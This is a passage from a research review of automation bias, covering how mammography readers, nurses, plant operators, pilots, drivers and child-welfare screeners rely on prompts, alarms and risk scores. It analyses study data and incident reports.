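Alberdi and colleagues found signs in the raw data that the software had changed readers' decisions in both directions. This counts against the simplest explanation, that readers ignored the prompts, though they had some reason to ignore them, since the software put at least one prompt on 99 of the 120 normal cases.

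### What the average hid

Without prompts, readers made 741 errors in 2,994 decisions about cancers. In 314 of these errors, the reader missed a cancer that the software had marked in the right place. If the prompts had corrected all 314 and caused no new errors, readers would have missed 14.3% of the cancers instead of 24.7%. When readers could see the prompts, they still missed correctly marked cancers 279 times, only 35 fewer than without them. Their errors on the other cancers rose from 427 to 445.

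Alberdi and colleagues also compared each reader's two decisions about the same case and counted how often they differed. They classed the software's output for a cancer as correct if a prompt fell on the cancer, and its output for a normal case as correct only if there were no prompts.

| Cases | Software's output | Decisions that got worse with prompts | Decisions that got better | Odds of worse against better |
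|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | Correct | 113 | 147 | 0.77 |
| Cancers | Wrong | 89 | 73 | 1.22 |
| Normal | Correct | 42 | 103 | 0.41 |
| Normal | Wrong | 495 | 443 | 1.12 |

Readers' decisions about cancers improved more often than they got worse when the software was right, and got worse more often than they improved when it was wrong. The odds differ by a factor of 1.6 between the two cases, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03). (The paper gives the odds for correctly marked cancers as 0.73, but this is a misprint.) Across all the cancers, 220 decisions improved and 202 got worse, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

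Many of these changes probably had nothing to do with the software, because experts often change their minds when they see the same mammogram again. The difference between the 89 decisions that got worse and the 73 that got better could easily be chance on its own. There is better evidence of an effect in how the balance between the two shifted depending on whether the software's output was correct, for both normal cases and cancers.

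The error rate showed a statistically significant change only on normal cases without prompts. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of these when they worked alone and 9.7% when they could see that the software had marked nothing. The software was built to help readers notice cancers, but its main benefit was that they wrongly recalled fewer healthy women, which its designers do not seem to have planned.

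The software tended to miss the same cancers that readers missed. Without its help, readers missed 14% of the cancers it marked correctly and 57% of those it didn't. These correlated errors limited how much even a sensible reader could have gained from the software.

Povyakalo and colleagues found that the software helped weaker readers and hindered the best ones. The 44 weaker readers gained 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers lost 14.5 points on the 15 hardest. The estimate of that loss rests on only about 90 pairs of decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 26 points. The researchers also identified the best readers from their results without the software, so some of these readers may have been lucky in those sessions and would have done worse the next time anyway.

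An earlier reanalysis, *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), largely avoided this problem by ranking readers on their combined results with and without the software. It found that the most effective 10–20% of readers still did worse with the software on cancerous features of moderate difficulty, even when the software marked them correctly. The researchers suggest that prompts may have distracted these readers, or that the many false prompts may have taught them to be less suspicious of a doubtful feature when the software marked it. The second explanation would mean that some of the best readers had learned to treat a prompt as the opposite of what its designers intended.

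For this paper, the team re-examined the forms on which readers had marked each feature and rated how suspicious it looked. In about 13.5% of the recalls of women with less obvious cancers, the reader had suspected something other than the cancer, so the recall was correct partly by luck. The proportion was about the same with and without prompts, so it does not explain the software's effects, but it means that the number of women recalled overstates how many cancers readers recognised.

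### Cases on which the software often failed

The trial contained few cancers that the software had left without a prompt. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, put prompts only in the wrong place on 11 and put none on the other 9. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the software's prompts. The researchers did not tell them that the software would miss far more cancers than before.

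These readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% when readers had prompts in the trial. To test whether the software had misled them or the cancers were harder to see, the researchers showed the same cases without prompts to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%. Six senior readers then re-examined the cancers, and the researchers excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram. On the remaining 24, average sensitivity was 61% with prompts and 73% without.

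| Type of case | Number of cases | Recalled by readers with prompts | Recalled by readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, prompts only elsewhere | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| Cancer, no prompts | 5 | 33% | 54% |
| Normal, with prompts | 12 | 8% | 13% |
| Normal, no prompts | 18 | 6% | 12% |

The largest loss was on cancers with no prompts, although only five of these remained. The comparison is also between different readers, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the group without prompts only after seeing how badly the others had done.

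Better qualifications don't obviously explain the difference, since only six of the 19 readers without prompts were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 with prompts. But readers with prompts also did nine percentage points worse on correctly marked cancers, which missing prompts cannot explain. This gap was not statistically significant. If it still reflects a general difference between the groups, missing prompts would account for only 12 of the 21 points lost on unmarked cancers, and the loss on cancers with misplaced prompts would shrink from 12 points to three.

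Readers with prompts also recalled fewer normal cases, so they had not simply become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. A rough calculation from the averages gives them a d′ of 1.1 on cases without prompts, compared with 1.3 for the other group. The larger difference is in their threshold for recalling a woman, which was about half a standard deviation higher. Signal detection theory predicts a shift in this direction when a case has no prompts.

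Some readers did not notice how much worse the software had become. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of the ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

### Watching readers at work

Sociologists in Alberdi and colleagues' group observed and filmed readers for about a month in total, in trial conditions and everyday screening. They asked readers to think aloud, then discussed the difficult cases with them.

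Readers wanted to know why the software had marked something. They might decide, for example, that a prompt marked several overlapping shadows that together looked like a lump but could be "picked apart" into harmless pieces. At other times they couldn't explain a prompt. Trying to explain the prompts helped them build their "biography" of the software. They valued its consistency and its ability to point out subtle signs, but complained that it marked too much and missed obvious features.

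They also used the prompts to settle doubtful cases. The reader who said she would probably have let a case go without the prompt was looking at dense breast tissue, which is hard to read. She did not think the feature looked like a mass. Other readers treated a missing prompt as evidence against a recall. The researchers running the trial had advised readers to use prompts only to direct their attention and to rely on their own judgement for the decision.

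The trial's figures support Alberdi and colleagues' argument that it can be rational to treat a missing prompt as evidence against cancer. The software put at least one prompt on more than 90% of the cancers, but also on 83% of the normal cases. So the presence of any prompt multiplied the odds of cancer by only about 1.1, while the absence of prompts more than halved them. If six in 1,000 women in ordinary screening had cancer, then at the same error rates, two or three in every 1,000 women with unmarked mammograms would have it. Readers may also have had too little time to examine every prompt in detail.

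But these odds average over easy and difficult cases, and readers are most likely to want reassurance on the difficult ones. In the follow-up set, a missing prompt was also weaker evidence that a case was cancer-free. One in three unmarked cases was a cancer, compared with fewer than one in five in the trial, and nobody had told the readers about this difference.

Everyday screening differs from both studies in ways that could weaken or strengthen the habit. Readers can consult earlier mammograms and medical records, and they often discuss a case with colleagues before deciding. They also have much longer to learn how the software behaves, but they see far fewer cancers from which to learn how it fails.

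### Modern AI and eye tracking

Newer AI products also score how suspicious each marked area looks. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested one made by Lunit with ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases alone, then again with the AI six weeks later. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 normal cases.

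On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) alone to 39% (between five and six) with the AI. On the 14 normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Readers made fewer false recalls on these cases with the AI, even though its marks were a reason to make more.

An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests how this could happen. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on one normal mammogram when they read it without the AI. Only two did with the AI, although it had marked three areas, two scored at 35 out of 100 and one at 10. Readers may have taken these low scores as reassurance.

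The order of the readings could also explain part of the change. Every reader used the AI in the second round, so anything that made readers less likely to recall women the second time would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity, as happened here. A comparison group that read the cases twice without the AI would have shown the size of this effect, though repetition alone seems unlikely to account for a fall of 32 points.

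Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience with AI support. People may therefore start to rely on the absence of marks well before they have had time to learn how a particular product fails.

AI support can also improve results. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI. Their measure of accuracy, the probability that a reader would find a randomly chosen cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case, rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with the AI. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that average sensitivity was 81.7% without the AI and 87.2% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

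With the AI, the radiologists in this study looked directly at 9.5% of the breast's area instead of 11.1%, but they looked at the part that contained the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4.

The two studies are compatible. Looking at fewer places helps if the AI has marked the right ones and can do harm if it hasn't, and Taib's team had chosen cases in which the AI often missed the cancer. As a rough illustration, suppose AI support raises readers' sensitivity by 5.5 percentage points on the cancers it marks and lowers it by 32 points on those it misses. Readers will then find more cancers overall as long as the AI misses fewer than about 15% of them. It missed 35% in Taib and colleagues' test set.

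Marks from detection software do not always make people search less. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers found abnormalities sooner when the software drew boxes around suspicious areas. They also spent longer on each image and looked at more of the lungs.

### AI in screening programmes

On average, AI support seems to do more good than harm in ordinary screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 105,934 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading by two people, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

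The trial compared whole screening workflows, so it cannot show whether readers became less careful with mammograms that the AI had not marked. Readers could have missed some cancers for this reason and still found more overall than they would have without the AI.

It is hard to tell from test sets how common such misses would be in practice. Cancer is rare in screening, which makes a missing mark more reliable but also leads people to miss a larger share of the cancers, as the Harvard researcher Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging. Hall quotes an editorial by the Austrian radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that experienced readers used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Some readers in the 2004 follow-up overlooked a much larger change.

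*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes software used in Germany that tagged some mammograms as normal in the list of cases waiting for a reader. Some radiologists used the tags to organize their reading, which had little to do with finding cancer. They read all the tagged cases in the viewer with AI support, then switched to different software for the rest.

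They did this partly to make meetings easier. Radiologists discuss suspicious cases together, and annotations made in one viewer did not display properly in the other. Radiologists whose colleagues were not using the AI viewer therefore found it more convenient to read suspicious cases in their colleagues' software. As a result, the mammograms read with AI included a disproportionate number of normal cases, and the researchers had to change their analysis plan. The habit may not have harmed patients, but it meant that these radiologists read the more suspicious cases without the AI viewer's help.

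### Searching less or judging differently

A reader who misses an unmarked cancer may have searched the image less thoroughly, or she may have noticed something doubtful and taken the missing prompt as a sign that it was harmless. Making her finish her own search before she sees any prompts should help with the first problem, but she could still make the second mistake after a complete search.

In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues favoured the explanation that readers judged features differently. The observers had heard readers use missing prompts in this way, and the team had found no evidence that readers searched less thoroughly. The 2004 paper also reports that, with the software, readers moved closer to the correct decision on normal cases they had been unsure about without it. Some of this shift could have happened without the software, because unsure readers have more room to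 change their minds, but the researchers did not find the same pattern for cancers.

The forms that Alberdi and colleagues analysed in 2008 suggest instead that readers may have searched less thoroughly when they used the software. With it, the share of cancerous features without a correct prompt that readers judged suspicious fell by 3.7 percentage points. The share they marked at all, including those they rated as probably harmless, fell by 4.7 points. Readers therefore marked slightly fewer of these features as probably harmless, though they should have marked more if they had noticed the same features and only rated them lower. However, readers may also have noticed some features and dismissed them without marking them.

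Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of how readers search. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers in Taib and colleagues' study fixed their gaze on a spot 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. On normal cases that the AI wrongly marked, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. Hall quotes the researchers' conclusion that "reduced search effort" left cancers undetected. The researchers saw no such changes when the AI was right.

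These changes are small, about 6% and 4%, while the number of cancers that readers found fell by almost half. A lower fixation rate also does not show whether a reader looked at the cancer she missed. She may have looked around less because she had already decided that the case was normal. A better test would compare how often readers look at the same unmarked cancers with and without the AI, in random order. If they look at the cancers just as often with the AI but recall fewer of them, less searching cannot be the main reason.

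Software can change how experts judge an image. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but for only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. However, a wrong rating is more explicit advice than a missing mark, so a missing mark may affect judgement less.

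In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI, which is hard to explain as general over-trust in AI. Experienced readers may be fairly good at rejecting a wrong opinion they can see and examine, yet still miss a cancer when the AI has given them nothing to examine.

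Both explanations are probably right some of the time. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating itself, their reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, they mostly said they trusted the AI more than themselves.

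## Hospitals, control rooms, cockpits and cars: fieldwork, incident reports and road trials

A reader in breast screening examines one case at a time, and the software's marks stay on her screen until she decides. Nurses, plant operators, pilots and drivers, by contrast, receive signals in the middle of other work, often from equipment they have used for years. In these settings researchers can seldom choose who gets an alarm, so most evidence comes from watching people work or from incident reports. Cars are the main exception, because researchers can fit a device to some and leave it out of others.

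### Hospitals

Bitan and colleagues recorded the alarms from one baby's monitor at a time in an Israeli neonatal unit, for 30 hours and 42 minutes over 47 sessions. An observer pressed a button whenever a nurse treated that baby. Each monitor sounded 16.7 times an hour on average, so a nurse with three babies would have had about 50 alarms an hour. Going to the baby each time and staying for the usual 32 seconds would have taken her 27 minutes of every hour.

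The nurses treated the baby within a minute of 9.8% of alarms, while the chance of a treatment in any given minute was 10.8%, so on this measure the alarms made no difference. The result was different for alarms that lasted more than five seconds.

| Cause of alarm | All alarms | Baby treated within a minute | Alarms over 5 seconds | Baby treated within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high oxygen | 398 | 10.4% | 208 | 20.1% |
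| Heart rate | 102 | 7.8% | 36 | 18.9% |
| Breathing rate | 23 | 13.3% | 8 | 40% |

Treatment was about twice as likely as usual after a longer oxygen or heart alarm. The figure for breathing is higher, but it is based on only eight alarms.

The table also implies that almost no treatments followed the 190 shorter oxygen alarms, a pattern Bitan and colleagues do not discuss. Both 10.4% of all 398 oxygen alarms and 20.1% of the 208 longer ones come to about 41 or 42 treatments, so nearly all of the treatments must have followed the longer alarms. Chance alone would have produced about 20 after the shorter ones. Nurses may have taken an alarm that stopped by itself as a sign that the baby could wait. But the table must contain some error or inconsistency in counting, because the published figures for shorter time windows imply about four treatments within 15 seconds of the shorter alarms, which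 is more than they imply within a minute.

Bitan and colleagues conclude that nurses use alarms to adjust the order of their work. This fits the finding that longer alarms made treatment more likely, even though more than 90% of alarms were not followed by treatment within a minute.

The study does not show the reordering directly, because the observer watched one baby at a time and did not record whether a treatment was already due. A long alarm could have brought forward a scheduled treatment or led to an additional one. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow all the babies assigned to a nurse and see whether one baby's alarm delayed another's care.

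There was also no control group, since nobody could switch the alarms off to see what nurses would do without them. Sicker babies have more alarms and need more treatment, so Bitan and colleagues compared the rate of treatment after an alarm with the same baby's overall rate. Longer alarms still made a clear difference for babies who needed frequent treatment, but none for those who needed little. The difference therefore cannot be explained simply by some babies being sicker than others. However, a baby's condition can also worsen for ten minutes, during which the monitor sounds more and the nurse, who can see the baby, would have come more often anyway.

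A more recent study found that staff also learn from alarms they do not act on. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* (Mosch, Sümer and colleagues, 2024) reports 102 hours of observation in a German intensive-care unit, where a researcher followed nurses and doctors through their shifts and then interviewed them. Staff mostly paused or ignored alarms unless they were red, the most urgent kind. Yet nurses and doctors relied on the pattern of alarms to stay informed about their patients. One doctor explained that alarms go off constantly when a patient deteriorates, so staff learn something about the patient's condition before they see the patient. With less sensitive alarm limits, this doctor expected to notice only when things were already very bad.

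On this account, an alarm that needs no response can still be useful as part of a trend. Bitan and colleagues similarly conjecture that a drop in alarms, rather than a rise, might signal trouble, because a healthy baby sets them off by moving. Neither study tested whether a change in the number of alarms predicts a change in the patient's condition. If it does, removing "useless" alarms could deprive hospital staff of information they had been using. For this reason, Bitan and colleagues advise caution, though they recommend fewer alarms.

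Staff may not mention such uses unless somebody asks. Mosch and colleagues asked staff to draw a pie chart of everything they thought about during a shift. Two of the five who completed it included alarms, and none included monitoring. When the researcher asked where monitoring played a part, they linked it to most of their tasks. The study covers one ward, and the ward manager suggested which nurses to follow, so other units may work differently.

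### Control rooms

Nuclear power plant operators spend most of their time watching a plant that is running normally. In the mid-1990s, a team led by Randall Mumaw observed and interviewed operators at two Canadian plants. Roth, a member of the team, reports in her summary, *Finishing the Interface Design*, that operators reduced meaningless changes on their displays, made important information stand out and created information that the designers had not intended. She calls this "finishing the design". The team's full paper, *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (2000), adds that operators offloaded some of their mental work onto the control panels.

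Operators have good reason to do this. In the kind of control room Kluge (2014) describes in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, a serious failure can make 500 warning indicators change in the first minute. Even on a quiet day, many indicators are on for reasons everyone already knows, such as maintenance. An operator who wants to follow one slowly changing value has to find a way to make it noticeable.

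In *Method and apparatus for user-initiated alarms in process control system*, a patent from the industrial control systems maker Honeywell, Guerlain (2002) writes that operators in process plants have left the doors of chart recorders open to remind themselves that a value needs closer attention. The patent also reports that some operators have bypassed security controls and changed the limits of safety alarms to track a value.

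Suppose an operator must open a valve when a tank is 60% full, and the tank has a safety alarm at 90%. If he moves the alarm to 60%, he can do other work until it sounds. As in the laboratory experiments with reminders, he no longer has to keep the plan in mind. But until he resets the alarm, nothing will warn him at 90%. He may forget to change it back, forget the original setting, or go home without telling the next shift. An open recorder door carries much less risk because it removes no protection.

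Guerlain's solution is a separate set of alarms that operators can set for themselves without changing the safety limits. Her account is evidence that these practices occurred but not that they were common, because it gives no numbers and a patent has to present a problem that the invention solves. Roth's summary gives no numbers either. No one compared crews who rearranged their displays with crews who left them alone, so the fieldwork can't show whether rearranging them made the plants safer.

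Operators can also use alarms meant for someone else. Kluge describes a Canadian plant where four reactors are controlled from one open room. Each operator can see the alarms on the other three units and so follow what is happening across the plant.

In other control rooms, people use an alarm to confirm that planned work has begun. For *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016) spent 18 hours with six operators in a London control room that supplies electricity to railway lines. The operators handled 22 alarms, 11 of which were expected, for example because a maintenance team was testing equipment. In these cases the operator was usually on the phone to the team, and the alarm matched what the team said.

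The researchers divided each episode into 15-second intervals. Operators used the phone in 59% of intervals during expected alarms and 13% during unexpected ones, and the main display in 22% and 52% respectively. The researchers report both differences as statistically significant, but they treated intervals from the same alarm as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The direction of the differences is still plausible, because someone who already knows the cause of an alarm has less need to search for it.

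A real fault can occur in the same area as the maintenance, and operators may miss it because they usually do not check other sources when they expect an alarm. Some operators recalled unexpected alarms that people had attributed to engineering work, though they noticed the mistake in time. They thought the risk was greatest on night shifts, when most alarms do come from maintenance.

Sometimes operators know that they can't tell a false signal from a real one. Carvalho, Santos and Vidal (2008), in *Human System Interface Design and Operators Cognitive Strategies*, filmed crews at a Brazilian nuclear plant for about 24 hours during a reactor shutdown and startup. Instrument tests set off so many alarms that the supervisor wanted to disable the sound from inside an equipment cabinet, against the rules. The automatic controls, which used the same signals as the alarms, had begun to block important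 systems. The reactor operator complained that the crew did not know whether the tests or a real problem had caused this.

The same study describes a leak from an auxiliary tank, which a worker noticed while walking round the plant during start-up. If the tank's level had fallen far enough, the reactor could have shut down automatically. The control room had no alarm for this tank, only a chart recorder on a side panel, so an operator who took the absence of alarms to mean that the plant was fine would have been wrong.

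### Cockpits

Before take-off, an airline crew sets the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give the wings enough lift at low speed, and confirms the setting with a checklist. As a backup to the checklist, a warning sounds if the pilots open the throttles with the wrong setting. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a report for NASA, Wiener and Curry (1980) asked when operators treat warnings "as primary devices rather than as backup devices", and whether this is wise. They listed this as a question for research and did not answer it.

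In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) wrote that incident reports suggested some devices had in practice become the primary source of alerts after working dependably for a while. His main examples were take-off configuration warnings and altitude alerters.

An altitude alerter compares the aircraft's height with the altitude that a pilot has dialled in. It signals when the aircraft gets close to that altitude, so that the crew can prepare to level off, and again if the aircraft later strays from it. The crew should track the altitude themselves. Waiting for the signal instead does little harm as long as the device works and the pilot has dialled in the right number. But if the pilot has misheard the controller and dialled in the wrong one, the alerter will signal at the wrong height and seem to confirm the mistake.

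The alerter can also fail as a primary warning even when it works perfectly. Wiener and Curry describe the 1972 Eastern Airlines crash in the Florida Everglades, in which the crew became absorbed in a faulty indicator light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The cockpit recording contains the altitude alert's chime, but the crew flew into the ground without noticing that they were descending.

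But neglected checks do not prove that a crew was relying on the alerter. *Altitude deviations*, an analysis of ten pilots' reports, describes the pilots and their equipment as a system in which each part can catch the others' errors. The system breaks down when distractions or other tasks keep people from making the checks. A crew that was too busy to watch the altitude could file a report very similar to that of a crew that relied on the alerter to watch it.

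Incident reports also lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which the event could have happened. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, found 370 relevant reports in a US database for 2015–2020 and analysed them for hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences. The usual hit and false-alarm rates can't be calculated from these reports, because hardly anyone reports that an alert correctly stayed silent.

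Finding out how often alerts are unnecessary requires counting all of them, which a study cited by Ruskin and colleagues did for air traffic control at cruising altitudes. Controllers did not need to intervene after 62% of alerts about possible conflicts between aircraft and 91% of alerts about low altitude. These figures are not false-alarm rates, because a controller may already have solved the problem when the alert appears and has no way to tell the system.

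Three accidents often appear in discussions of reliance on take-off warnings. In each, the crew tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, and the warning did not sound.

| Accident | Deaths | What happened to the crew's check | Why the warning was silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest 255, Detroit, 1987 | 156 | The crew did not use the taxi checklist | It had no electrical power, for unknown reasons |
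| Delta 1141, Dallas–Fort Worth, 1988 | 14 | The first officer gave the correct answer for the flaps, but they were not set | It had an intermittent fault |
| Spanair 5022, Madrid, 2008 | 154 | An interruption cut the checklist short, and the co-pilot later recited the right setting | It did not work, and investigators could not establish why |

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the two American accidents, and Spain's accident investigation commission investigated the one in Madrid. For each accident, the agency's official statement of cause cited both the crew's failure to set or check the flaps and the failure of the warning, but not reliance on the warning. Billings suggested that connection for Northwest and Delta, writing that reliance on a usually dependable system "may have affected" how the pilots thought and behaved.

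The details fit his suggestion only loosely. In both the Delta and Spanair cases, somebody stated the correct flap setting aloud, so the crews did not consciously leave the flaps to the warning. They seem to have recited the expected answer without looking. People may do this more readily when they know that a horn will catch a mistake, but they also do it where there is no horn.

The fact that the same pattern occurred three times doesn't show that crews relied on the warning, either. A crew that forgets to set the flaps will normally hear a working warning and stop, so almost all accidents of this kind happen on flights where the crew forgot and the warning also failed. The pattern would be the same even if no crew had ever relied on the warning.

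Even if crews came to rely on the warning, they could still be safer with it. Suppose that crews without a warning would try to take off without flaps once in 100,000 flights, and that the warning fails 1% of the time. If crews remained equally careful, the warning would reduce such take-offs to one in 10 million. If they became ten times as forgetful, the figure would be one in a million, which is ten times what the designers expected but still a tenth of the rate without a warning. To measure the real effect, airlines would need to count how many times per thousand flights the warning catches a missed setting, and compare this with how often crews missed it before they had the warning.

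Ground proximity warnings have a similar history. Billings reports that crashes in which crews flew a sound aircraft into the ground fell sharply after airlines installed the warnings in 1975. He also cites some evidence that incidents of flight "toward terrain" had taken their place. A successful warning would turn crashes into near misses even if crews were as careful as before, so this change doesn't by itself show that crews had come to rely on the warning to monitor their height.

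A crew that relies on a warning's silence at least needs to know that the warning is working. After the Detroit accident, the manufacturer recommended that crews test the take-off warning before every flight. Spanair, which flew the same type of aircraft, required the test less often. When the warning failed on its flight in Madrid, the crew took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

### Cars

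Anti-lock brakes are a good test of risk compensation because drivers know they have them, although the brakes do not advise the driver. They keep the wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. In a well-known trial, a Munich taxi company ran some cars with anti-lock brakes and others without. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through technical measures?*, report that the taxis had 747 accidents in three years. The cars with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference was not statistically significant, and their accidents were no less severe.

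The researchers looked for an explanation in how people drove. Observers posing as passengers took 113 trips without knowing which brakes the taxi had. They rated drivers with anti-lock brakes as taking bends more sharply, keeping less accurately to their lane and causing more conflicts with other traffic. These drivers were also faster, but at only one of four measuring points. Hidden sensors in 20 taxis recorded very hard braking more often in those with anti-lock brakes. This may reflect riskier driving, but anti-lock brakes also let a careful driver brake harder in an emergency.

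In a fourth year, the accident rate fell sharply for both groups after the company started charging drivers part of the cost of repairs and threatening to dismiss those with bad records. This change had no comparison group, but the drop suggests that drivers had been taking some risks they could avoid when they had a reason to.

Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997), in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes among taxi drivers*, filmed 213 taxis in Oslo on the road to the airport. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely, while airbags had no detectable effect. Unlike brakes, airbags do nothing until a crash happens, so drivers don't experience them in daily driving. But the researchers did not assign the cars, so drivers who like to follow closely may have preferred newer taxis with better brakes.

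Results for ordinary drivers are mixed. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, analysed US crash records and found that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes overall by 6% for cars, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and with other vehicles on wet roads offset an increase in fatal crashes in which a car left the road. Risk compensation could explain the increase, but it could also be that drivers who swerve in a panic may steer off the road with anti-lock brakes, where locked wheels would have made them slide straight on.

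Collision warnings are closer to the alarms in hospitals and cockpits. In a US government trial reported in *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems* (2011), Sayer and colleagues lent 108 people a car for 40 days. The car had a system that warned of collisions ahead, unsafe lane changes and drifting out of lane, which was off for the first 12 days and on for the other 28. With the system on, drivers drifted out of their lane about half as often, 7.6 times per 100 miles instead of 14.6, and used their indicators more. When following another car, they spent 24% of the time within one second of it, up from 21%.

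Risk compensation predicts this small increase. It might also predict that drivers would take up more distracting activities, but the trial did not find this. Everyone drove without the system first, so some of the changes could have come from getting used to the car.

Ben-Yaacov, Maltz and Shinar found the opposite effect on following distance in *Effects of an in-vehicle collision avoidance warning system on short- and long-term driving performance* (2002). Their 30 drivers at first overestimated their distance from the car ahead. After briefly using a device that warned them when they were too close, they kept longer distances, and still did six months later. They had apparently used the warning to correct their own judgement, much as the Frost Hollow participant used his late vibration to correct his count. This kind of use becomes safer over time because the driver needs the device less.

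The two systems sounded under different conditions. A driver whose device beeps at every short gap learns what a safe gap looks like, while one whose device beeps only when a collision seems likely can learn how close she can drive without setting it off. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies also differed in many other ways.

On balance, warnings of a collision ahead seem to prevent crashes. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates*, compared US cars with and without these systems. Cars with a warning alone ran into the car ahead 27% less often, and cars that could also brake by themselves hit it 50% less often. These figures include the effect of any extra risks drivers took because of the system. People who pay for an optional safety system may be more careful than those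 who don't, which could account for part of the difference.

Systems that steer and keep a safe distance leave the driver with little to do except watch. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 people for *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. Ten of them had a Volvo that could also keep itself in the middle of its lane. After a month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement with this system on as they had been at the start. Once they were used to it, they were over 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove without assistance.

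Carmakers try to prevent this with reminders, but drivers learn how those work too. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, described a trial in which 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot drove a Tesla for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, which appear when the car does not detect enough force on the steering wheel. Drivers quickly learned to nudge the wheel before the reminder escalated to a louder warning. As they learned the interval between reminders, they spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things.

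The reminder was meant to bring the driver's attention back to the road, but these drivers also used it to learn how long they could look away. The Frost Hollow participant did something similar when he stayed to finish filling his gauge after the vibration. A carmaker that measured only how quickly drivers responded would have recorded an improvement. The trial was too small to show whether the habit led to crashes. It also had no group using Autopilot without reminders, so it can't show whether drivers would have been even less attentive without them.

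## Logs, interviews and surveys about risk scores, chatbots and AI agents

Drivers often find out within seconds whether a warning was right, but people who act on a risk score or a chatbot's answer may not find out for years, if ever. Researchers have studied these systems mainly by interviewing people at work and analysing usage logs, which show what someone typed or clicked but seldom what happened next.

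### A risk score for child-welfare calls

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners at a child-protection hotline recommend whether to investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect, and a supervisor decides. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored reports from 1 to 20, using government records about the family. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the tool as an aid to screeners that estimates how likely a judge is to remove the child from home within two years. Supervisors must go through an override process to dismiss a report with one of the highest scores.

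*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) is based on about 37 hours of observation and interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors. The county had told these workers little about how the score worked because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. So they investigated it themselves. Screeners would read a family's records, guess the score and then run the tool, sometimes as an informal bet. Screeners and supervisors also ran it on slightly different versions of a report, for example with and without one relative, to see how much the score changed.

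Screeners correctly inferred that earlier reports and younger children tend to raise the risk score. But many also thought every additional person raised it, when additional children actually lower it. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect, then reran the tool with new allegations and saw the score go up.

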